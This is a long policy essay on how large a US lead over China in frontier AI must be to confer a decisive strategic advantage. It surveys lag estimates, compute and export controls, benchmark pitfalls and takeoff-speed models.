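# How long a lead in frontier AI must last to become a decisive strategic advantage

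## What the question asks and what its terms mean

Companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI systems in the world, and most people who follow both think the American ones are some months ahead. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that the American lead was about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, puts it at six to nine months and concludes that "really, every month counts," as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Some writers believe that the first country to build a sufficiently powerful AI could put itself beyond challenge, while others think a lead of this size will hardly matter.

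Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that a lead of months could be enough. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at nearly every mental task) would bring complete military dominance. If AI progress became very rapid, he thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Anthropic makes a more guarded claim in *2028* (2026). The company makes the Claude models and competes with Chinese laboratories, so it has a stake in the matter. It wants policies that would secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which it calls "enormously advantageous", but it denies that the AI contest has a finish line.

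Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, also sees no finish line but draws a different conclusion. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), he compares frontier laboratories to the makers of a car whose top speed rises from 300 miles an hour to 500. A few racing drivers care, but 100 is enough for everyone else. The people who need the best AI are those in cybersecurity, military espionage and some kinds of research, for whom the second best "just may not work". He expects that, for the economy as a whole, how firms fit AI into jobs will matter much more than which country reached the frontier first. McDonald and Burrows go further in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, a commentary for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. They argue that the ability to deploy AI at scale matters far more than the frontier does.

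*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into camps that match this disagreement fairly well. Believers in a "dominance doctrine" expect that once AI can do most AI research, a country with even a small lead could make it insurmountable. Believers in a "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without producing any military technology that lets one country prevail over all the others. A third camp expects humans to lose control of superintelligent AI, in which case neither country wins. People in the first two camps could agree that the American lead is six months and still disagree about what would follow from it.

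### Frontier AI, computing power and export controls

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are close behind. A developer trains such a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through a mathematical function and adjusting the billions of numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its output. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, done in data centres by specialised chips, many of them designed by the American company Nvidia.

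Computing power, or "compute", is the capacity to do that arithmetic. Developers need compute to train models, test new methods, and run finished models for users. A country short of chips could therefore have an excellent model but be able to run relatively few copies of it, which matters a good deal if the aim is to use the AI in laboratories and arsenals.

Export controls are legal limits on what companies may sell abroad. The American government uses them to restrict China's supply of the most advanced AI chips, and it has brought allies into restrictions on the machines that make such chips (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). Controls on chips alone would let China buy the machines and make its own chips. The most important machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, so the United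 States cannot restrict their sale by itself. Anthropic argues that without these machines, Chinese chipmakers cannot match American and allied supply in quantity or quality.

Chinese developers get around export controls on chips through smuggling and remote access, which means renting time on chips in another country instead of importing them. Sullivan said that China produces only about 4 per cent as many chips as Nvidia, but that these routes bring its effective share closer to 40 per cent.

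In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that export controls on chips had become more important after DeepSeek came close to American performance at lower cost. The controls handicap his company's competitors, but people without that interest also think they have an effect. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) names the chip ban as one big reason for the American lead. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* adds a second reason, that Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, have less money to spend on chips.

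### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it takes months or less and slow if it takes years. Those who expect a fast takeoff usually argue that AI systems may come to do the work of AI researchers, and that better AI would then produce still better AI without waiting for people. According to Amadori and colleagues, believers in dominance infer that if the quality of a country's AI sets the speed of its AI research, the leading country also improves faster, and the gap can only widen.

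If a takeoff lasts five years, a country six months behind trails the leader by a tenth of the takeoff, and the two will probably have systems of much the same kind. If the takeoff lasts only six months, the leader finishes it as the follower begins. Aschenbrenner has something like this faster case in mind when he writes that months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI.

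*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which opposes a race to superintelligence, also argues that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage only if its military capability pulled ahead extremely fast. If AI instead raised military strength gradually, as the spread of industrial technology did, rivals with their own projects could keep rough parity.

Takeoff speed, though, describes how fast AI improves, not how fast factories or armies change. A superhuman system might design a new interceptor missile in an afternoon, but its owners would still have to manufacture thousands of them. Anthropic expects some capabilities to avoid most of this delay. It claims that a government that controls a new model could deploy advances in autonomous targeting or in finding software flaws in "weeks, not years". That is easier to believe of finding software flaws,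 where the product is itself software, than of anything that needs new hardware.

### What "decisive" means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant superiority, in technology and otherwise, "sufficient to enable [its holder] to achieve complete world domination", as quoted by Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis. This is a very high standard, but the holder only has to be able to dominate the world to meet it, whether or not it does so.

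A government might have such an advantage and never use it, because it has moral scruples or fails to notice the advantage. It might also use the advantage without fighting. Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, proposes offering China a deal once an American victory is clear, with guarantees of non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on the spread of the technology. The difference between having an advantage and using it matters for timing, because an advantage that consists in being ahead ends when the follower catches up. A leader that wants to keep it must therefore use it before then. The obvious step, which Amadori and colleagues describe, is to stop every other AI programme by threat or by force.

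Much of what people call decisive falls well short of domination. Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology destroyed the Iraqi army, then the fourth largest in the world, in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. The victory was overwhelming, but it was in one war against a country without nuclear weapons, and it left Saddam Hussein in power.

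Mateusz cites Iraq for the opposite purpose. He lists it with Vietnam and Afghanistan as a war in which the United States tried to change or secure a government and failed, despite being far stronger by every measure. This is a little harsh on Iraq, since the 2003 invasion did remove the government, but he is still right that defeating an army does not amount to controlling a country. A decisive advantage over China would require even more, and Katzke and Futerman treat the ability to undermine nuclear deterrence as a separate condition of decisive military advantage.

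A lead in AI could also bring advantages that fall short of a decisive strategic advantage. The leader might be able to win a particular war, though with sizeable losses. It might get better terms in negotiations without being able to dictate them. Or it might permanently dominate the world economy, which RAND, an American research organisation, calls a decisive economic advantage. These advantages may require different leads. A rival may make concessions because it fears what is coming, before anyone has built a weapon. Lasting economic dominance takes years of growth, and a lead of months would have to hold or widen throughout those years.

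We can ask whether an American lead would be decisive against China, or whether China, some months behind, could still gain a decisive advantage of its own. The answer to both could be no, because each country might stay strong enough to block the other. Even strong advocates of an American lead take the second possibility seriously. Anthropic allows that China could make up for weaker models by building them into its economy and security services faster. Aschenbrenner fears that China could steal an American model's weights and then get through takeoff first by taking fewer precautions.

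In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster of Stanford University defines a lead by the tasks a skilled user can do with one country's products and not the other's. By that test China also has a lead today, at least for users who want a strong model they can run on their own machines without the developer's permission.

Whether the Chinese leadership wants world domination is a separate question. Mateusz (2025) found that the leadership had made no clear statement for or against pursuing AI of this kind, and judged that it cared mostly about particular applications.

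### The timing condition

Two further intervals connect a lead in AI to a lead in power. Conversion time is how long it takes to turn an AI capability into the factories, forces or weapons it makes possible. Response time is how long a rival needs to notice a threatening advance and act against it using means the rival already has, such as sabotage or a military threat. The condition that follows is simple arithmetic on these intervals, not a result from the literature.

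Start the clock on the day the leader's AI makes the decisive weapon or industry possible. The leader then has to build the thing and use it. The time it needs for both together must be shorter than each of these:

- the lag plus the follower's own conversion time, because otherwise the follower has an answer before the leader has finished;
- the rival's response time, because otherwise the rival can disrupt the project or blunt its effect.

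Suppose the follower lags by 6 months and both sides have a conversion time of 24 months. The leader fields its weapon at month 24. The follower reaches the same AI capability at month 6 and fields its weapon at month 30, so for 6 months the leader has a weapon that the follower cannot counter. If the follower's conversion time is instead 15 months, perhaps because it has more factories to use, it fields its weapon at month 21, three months before the leader.

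The same sum with other conversion times, and always with a lag of 6 months, gives these results:

| Leader's conversion time | Follower's conversion time | Leader fields | Follower fields | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | month 3 | month 9 | 6-month window |
| 24 months | 24 months | month 24 | month 30 | 6-month window |
| 24 months | 15 months | month 24 | month 21 | follower first by 3 months |
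| 60 months | 60 months | month 60 | month 66 | 6-month window |
| 60 months | 50 months | month 60 | month 56 | follower first by 4 months |

If two countries take equally long to turn frontier AI into factories and weapons, the follower gets them later by exactly as long as it lags in AI. A lag of a few months therefore gives the leader a window of a few months, whether building takes three months or five years.

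Slow conversion makes it easier for a faster builder to overtake the leader. To draw level, a follower six months behind must cut a quarter off the leader's conversion time if that time is 24 months, but only a tenth if it is 60. If the leader converts in three months, the follower cannot draw level, because even instant conversion would have it finishing at month 6. The claim that deployment matters more than the frontier is therefore strongest for things that take years to build and, if Anthropic is right that cyber weapons take weeks, weakest for those.

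Slow conversion also gives the rival time to respond. A rival that needs 18 months to notice and act can't stop a project that takes 3 months, but it has a fair chance of stopping one that takes 24, even if the leader would otherwise have ample time. The rival may also be able to respond before conversion begins. Katzke and Futerman point out that if other states can see early on that a project will end in a decisive advantage, they can interfere before it does.

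The lead must also last long enough for the leader to use its advantage. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition spent more than five months moving forces to the Gulf and then more than five weeks bombing before it began a ground war that lasted 100 hours. A six-month window would be too short for a similar campaign, but an attack on computer networks might need only a small part of that time.

This calculation is simplified, and the leader's window could be longer or shorter than it suggests. The lag on the day the clock starts could differ in either direction from the six months Sullivan sees now. The follower also doesn't have to copy the leader's weapon, and a cheap countermeasure may take less time to build than the weapon it counters. But the leader can keep inventing. If it stays six months ahead across the board and both countries build equally fast, each new weapon gives it another window,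 and by the time the follower can counter one weapon, the leader has already fielded the next. The calculation also doesn't measure how strong the weapon is. A country can meet the timing condition with months to spare and still have a weapon that can win a battle but not disarm a nuclear power.

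## How far behind China is, and what a lag in months measures

The six-month lag in the calculation above is Sullivan's figure. Most estimates from 2026 fall between four and nine months, but DeepSeek published results in April 2026 that put its newest model about two months behind, and the policy analyst Gregory Allen has put China 18 months behind. Much of this disagreement arises because people compare different models, use different tests, and count the months differently.

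### How to count the months

To measure a lag, an evaluator scores the follower's best model on standard tests called benchmarks and finds when the leader first had a model that good. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this for every day since 2023, using an index that combines many benchmarks. It takes the best Chinese model available each day and counts how long ago an American model first beat its score by more than one point. On this measure, China has trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The estimate predates the Chinese models of spring 2026. When Epoch made it, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

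The choice of starting date can change the measured lag by months. This example uses only three models from Epoch's May 2026 data: OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025 with a score of 150.0; Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025 with 153.5; and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026 with 151.6. Epoch's method counts from November, when an American model first exceeded Kimi K2.6's score, and gives a lag of five months. Treating Kimi K2.6 as roughly equal to GPT-5 and counting from GPT-5's release gives more than eight months.

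The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day for every day that China goes without a better model, then falls suddenly when one comes out.

Epoch AI's best-known recent estimate, from May 2026, is that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, while a closed model stays on its developer's computers and customers pay to use it. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated its index many times from random resamples of the results, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. This method makes the lag look shorter. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the lag is six months.

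The lag between open and closed models is a reasonable proxy for the gap between China and the United States, because nearly all of China's leading models have been open and America's best are closed. The proxy would fail if Chinese companies kept their best models to themselves, and Anthropic thinks they have started to.

### The main estimates

In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). According to DeepSeek's own results, the model was level with American models that were two months old.

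CAISI used nine benchmarks covering cyber operations, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine them it borrowed a method from the marking of school examinations, which treats models as students and tasks as questions. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, defined so that a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. It chooses the estimates that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight, which puts old and new models on one scale. DeepSeek V4 scored close to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

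CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls, so it isn't disinterested. But it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, while DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report.

The next Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did better. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released it in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and that in cyber operations it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By release date, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and a little over four months behind in cyber operations.

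Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag for cyber. In October 2026 the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open models trailed by about seven months. Broader estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours puts China six and a half months behind across dozens of tests, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it six to seven months behind.

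Sacks gave his estimate of six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. The most recent estimate is in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November. The article cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open models were three to six months behind, and reports that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and to American models' outputs. It also credits Epoch with finding a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and an American rival, but that appears to be the October figure, which covers only cyber skills.

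| Date (2026) | Who | What they compare | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | 8 |
| May | Epoch AI | open and closed models, many benchmarks | 4, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| June | David Sacks | China and the United States | 6 to 9 |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and the American models it resembles | about 6 overall, 4 in cyber |
| July | UK AI Security Institute | open models and the frontier, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
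| October | Epoch AI | open and closed models, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 |
| October | Jake Sullivan | China and the United States | about 6 |
| November | Tom's Hardware | open models and the frontier | 3 to 6, perhaps rising to 9 |

### Why scores can mislead

Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall of Chinese models at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent. Stanford University's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality, according to Axios's summary. Yet in November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index and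 the best American model scored 65, a shortfall of 28 per cent. Tom's Hardware attributes the gap partly to new American models and partly to a change in the tests.

A percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the test is. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 scored 96 per cent on one set of high-school mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 99, so neither had much room to do better. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Two models will have similar averages over many easy tests even if one is far better at difficult work.

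In July 2026, Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, beat the latest American models in a ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). The next day, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot's own benchmarks gave a similar impression. They compared Kimi K3 with models including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was only seven days older, and Anthropic's Fable 5, which was 37 days older. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes these small age gaps but disputes that China had caught up.

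A week later, British and American government testers published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber skills (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In one test, models had to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The testers also asked each model to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models achieved the most serious result, running code of their own choosing, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none.

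A model may do much better on some tests than others because its developer tuned it to well-known benchmarks, which raises its scores there by more than it raises its general ability. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger one's outputs, may have a similar effect if the copy learns the stronger model's answers to common problems but handles unfamiliar ones less well. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation for the cyber results, though nobody has shown this. gleech, a blogger, also suspects that Chinese models generalise less well to new tests.

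There is some evidence on the size of the distortion. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on. Its writers found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Applied to Epoch's four months, that would give nearly eight, about what CAISI found for DeepSeek V4. The post's writers call their data imperfect, and I wouldn't

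 lean on the exact factor.

Exaggeration by Chinese developers is probably not the main cause. SPAR (2026), a research programme, compared 194 scores that developers reported for their own models with results from independent tests. The developers' scores were 5 percentage points higher on average, but the inflation was about the same in both countries.

Measurements can also make the gap look too large. Private testers often rent Chinese models from outside hosting companies, and according to the LessWrong post, poor hosting may lower the scores. Hosting is less of a problem for CAISI's tests, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 itself and checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' results. But it switched off some of the American models' safeguards for the cyber tests, so those results measure the most the models can do, which is more than ordinary customers get.

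A lag in months can exaggerate a small shortfall in capability too. The longest gap Epoch has measured, 14 months, came just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024. A Chinese model that narrowly missed GPT-4's score that spring still counted as more than a year behind. A model can also trail on the hardest tests and still do most paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

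### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Nearly all these estimates compare models that the public can use. A laboratory has a model before it releases it, and can use it in the meantime for research or offer it to its government. If both countries' laboratories hold models back, the relation is simple:

true lag = public lag + American holding time − Chinese holding time.

Suppose the public lag is seven months, American companies hold their models for four months before release, and Chinese companies hold theirs for one. The true lag is then ten months. These holding times are invented, since outsiders don't know the real ones.

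Comparisons of publicly available models can understate the American lead. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, but CAISI was able to test it. On the browser exploits, GLM-5.2 achieved 21 per cent of the possible milestones, compared with 41 per cent for the best publicly available American model in the comparison and 57 per cent for Mythos Preview. Leaving out Mythos Preview cuts the American lead on this test from 36 percentage points to 19.

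Governments can widen the difference between public and true lags. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company responded by shutting off access for everyone. Such a shutdown makes the public American lead look smaller although China has gained nothing. ChinaTalk argues that longer delays before release might preserve the true lead, because Chinese companies would have to wait for new models to learn from.

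China may also have hidden models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good." He offered no evidence for this, but the public data can't rule it out.

### The shortage of computing power

China is much further behind in chips than in models. Anthropic cites a projection, based on company roadmaps, that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 4 per cent of Nvidia's aggregate computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The comparison leaves out China's other suppliers and the chips that Google and Amazon design, which American laboratories also use.

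Other estimates compare the countries' access to chips. A second study that Anthropic cites estimates that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. 80,000 Hours puts the present ratio at roughly 16. The two estimates must differ in what they count or how they count it, because tighter controls should not shrink the American advantage. Sullivan's estimate of nearly 40 per cent for China's effective share implies a far smaller advantage, with Nvidia only two and a half times ahead.

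Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad probably account for much of this disagreement, because estimates of what China can manufacture leave them out, while estimates of what its laboratories can use should include them. According to Anthropic, the Financial Times found that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on American chips in South-East Asia.

Compute spending differs as much between individual companies as between countries. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

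The specifications of China's chips are improving, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies two obstacles. Export controls on chipmaking machines make it more expensive to produce chips in large numbers, and the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. Epoch expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, though they can train on Chinese ones at extra cost. None of these ratios converts directly into months, because a country with a sixteenth of the compute would then probably be more than six months behind.

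### Anthropic's 12 to 24 months

In May 2026 Anthropic claimed that it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" if the United States and its allies acted at once. In its favourable scenario, American companies release models in 2028 that China cannot match until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic said the lead was then "at least several months", so the policies it proposed would have to roughly double the lead, and perhaps extend it much further.

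The claim rests on Anthropic's view that Chinese laboratories have the talent to compete but not the chips, and that they stay close through smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. Anthropic wants the US government to block all three, restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, and make clear in law that large-scale covert distillation is illegal. When Anthropic wrote this, US law restricted the sale of chips but not their rental abroad. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 for a bill to change this, but the Senate had not passed it.

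Three conditions must then hold. The controls must work, including in countries where China rents chips. China must fail to build enough good chips of its own. And a lead in compute must produce a lead in ideas, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and, increasingly, have AI do the research. Anthropic doesn't show how these assumptions lead to a gap of 12 months, or of 24.

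ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely behind American laboratories, which gives some support for the lower figure of 12 months. But following includes reading their published research and copying methods they have shown to work, and export controls and a ban on distillation would not stop that. A 12-month lead therefore looks possible if the policies work very well, but a 24-month lead would need something more, such as a widening compute gap that speeds up American research.

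Anthropic would profit from nearly everything it recommends. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, action against distillation protects its product, and it also asks Washington to promote American AI abroad. Its argument could still be right, and by November 2026 there was a first sign that tighter controls were having an effect. The Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Tom's Hardware reported that Zhipu had delayed new models because it lacked chips. But the article put the possible lag at nine months, which is still below Anthropic's lower figure.

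## Why the same lag in months can mean a small or a large gap in capability

Two people can agree that China is six months behind in AI and still disagree about how much better American AI is, because that depends on how much AI improves in six months. Most arguments that a lead of months could be decisive assume progress fast enough to turn a short lag into a large capability gap. An influential early version of the argument contained a mistake, which its author later found.

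### A 30-year lead at industrial speed

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one AI project would gain the ability to take over the world. He accepted the forecast of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who expected the future to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo was answering people who often cited Christiano and expected AI to develop as industry had, with steady growth across many competing projects, so that the leader would always face rivals only slightly weaker than itself.

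He later restated the argument as premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. For much of human history, a technological lead of 30 years was not enough for world domination.
2. During and after the Industrial Revolution, it was.
3. The lead a country needs therefore shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. At 10 to 100 times the industrial pace, 3 to 0.3 years would do.
4. Leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common today, and there could well be one in AI.
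5. The leader has a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for a few years.

Kokotajlo supports the second premise with military examples. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thinks one ship of a new type could often have beaten all the ships of the old type combined. Fighter aircraft sent back 30 years would have kept winning until they ran out of ammunition. He also uses chess's Elo ratings, in which a 400-point advantage gives about a 90 per cent chance of winning, and guesses that Germany in 1939 had roughly that advantage over the entire world of 1910.

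These are thought experiments, and Kokotajlo says he is no historian. No industrial power ever held a 30-year lead over all its rivals, so nobody has seen what such a lead would do. A German army sent back to 1910 would also have struggled to find fuel and spare parts, because the economy then didn't produce enough of either. And the examples concern great powers, which start with a large share of the world's wealth and soldiers. A company with the same technological lead would start with far less, though this objection is weak when the leader is the United States.

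The third premise can be used to test whether a six-month lead is long enough. At 10 times the industrial pace, six months is worth 5 years of industrial progress, and at 100 times it is worth 50. It reaches the required 30 years at 60 times the industrial pace, so a six-month lead is long enough only in the upper part of Christiano's range. Kokotajlo's 2019 post equates six months with 15 to 150 years, but that would take a speed-up of 30 to 300 times, which extends well beyond the forecast he had accepted.

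### Ideas and clock time

Kokotajlo used a simple model to show how a project could pull ahead. Each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. It can use its own hoard plus everything that anyone has published. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most ideas to work with, even if the rest of the world together discovers far more. If having more ideas helps a project find new ones, the leader's advantage grows. Kokotajlo inferred that the leader had a reasonable chance of staying far enough ahead.

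In January 2021, his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in clock time. The model shows the leader getting further ahead in ideas, but the argument required a lead in years.

Kokotajlo compares two projects that hoard everything to two identical cars accelerating up the ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. Suppose each car speeds up by 2 metres per second every second. When the second car sets off, the first is 9 metres ahead. Ten seconds later the first is 69 metres ahead, more than seven times as far, but the second car still needs three seconds to reach the spot where the first car is now.

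In his second case, the leader makes only 10 per cent of its discoveries itself and takes the other 90 per cent from public research, which its rivals can also use. It is as if a strong wind supplied most of the first car's acceleration and pushed the second car just as hard. The distance between the cars grows a little, but both are soon going so fast that the second car covers it in much less time.

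An example with invented numbers shows why this damages the argument. Suppose the leader has 300 more ideas than the follower, and the follower gains 100 a year, nearly all from public research, so the leader is three years ahead. If everyone's progress becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year and makes up the 300 in less than four months. To remain three years ahead, the leader would now need an advantage of 3,000 ideas.

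But a 30-year lead at the old pace also amounted to 3,000 ideas. Faster progress shortens the lead a country needs, as the third premise claims, but doesn't make that lead easier to get. The leader still has to build up the same advantage in ideas, which it can do only if its private discoveries speed up along with everyone's public ones. Kokotajlo concluded that holding a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

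He therefore withdrew the fifth premise but kept the second and fourth. He told a commenter that the corrected argument led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely AI progress is spread, the harder it is for anyone to gain a decisive advantage. He still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead.

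Christiano had conceded more than Kokotajlo expected. He agreed that it "wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time if progress accelerated. His doubts were about companies, so the two men were closer on a contest between the United States and China than their exchange suggests.

By 2025 Kokotajlo was making the short-lead argument again. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he wrote that a six-month lead, with everything moving 100 times faster than normal, should be worth about 50 years in military technology. The arithmetic is right this time, but the argument assumes that the leader is still six months ahead once progress has become that fast, which his correction had called into question. He thinks the leader could keep that lead because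 secrets would leak far more slowly than AI-run research advanced.

### Steady growth and accelerating growth

If capability grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, a fixed lag is a fixed ratio. With a doubling time of d months, a leader L months ahead has

2^(L/d)

times the follower's capability. A six-month lag means a ratio of 1.4 if capability doubles every year, 2 if it doubles every six months, and 64 if it doubles every month. The ratio then stays where it is for as long as the doubling time does. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes the same point about national economies: if America's output is eight times Britain's and both grow at the same exponential rate, it will still be eight times Britain's in a century.

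Growth can also accelerate. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, describes how a larger world economy has more capacity to innovate and may therefore double faster than before. AI research done by AI could accelerate in the same way. Forethought uses a simple formula for growth of this kind:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the starting level and k measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. As t increases, the bottom of the fraction shrinks. It reaches zero at the date T = 1/(kY₀), so a chart of Y rises ever more steeply and becomes vertical at T. The formula can be rewritten as

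Y(t) = 1 / (k(T − t)).

A follower on the same path, L months behind, heads for a vertical rise at T + L instead. Its level is 1/(k(T − t + L)), and dividing the leader's level by the follower's gives

ratio = (T − t + L) / (T − t).

The table applies this to a lag of six months, with a shorter and a longer lag for comparison.

| Months left until T | Ratio with a 2-month lag | Ratio with a 6-month lag | Ratio with a 12-month lag |
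|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1.17 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.33 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 |

With two years to go, a leader six months ahead is only 25% more capable than the follower. The same six-month lead makes it seven times as capable when one month remains. A two-month lead near the end gives a larger capability ratio than a one-year lead at the beginning.

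Nothing grows without limit, so real progress would level off before T, and the follower would then catch up. Suppose the leader stops improving one month before T, when its capability is seven times the follower's. The ratio falls to 4 after three months and 2 after five, and the two are level after six. Forethought expects something similar on a much larger scale, with other countries catching up once the leader reaches the limits of technology, unless the leader has used its lead to take something they can't get back, such as the resources of the solar system.

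The gap can widen sharply even without a vertical rise. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month takeoff with an index that runs from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of the index takes about 15 months and the second half about three. If two developers followed this path six months apart, the gap between them under Gan's equations would be 0.10 in month 6, 0.20 in month 12 and 0.71 in month 18, when the leader would have finished the takeoff and the follower would be less than a third of the way up the index.

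Having an economy seven times larger than a rival's is a huge advantage, but having seven times the effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) may not be. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought piece, estimates in the LessWrong discussion that a six-month lead could amount to about a million times more effective compute during a very fast takeoff. He thinks that might equal having 1,000 times more researchers who think four times faster and are also much smarter. Growing a millionfold in six months means doubling about every nine days, so his estimate depends on how fast the takeoff is.

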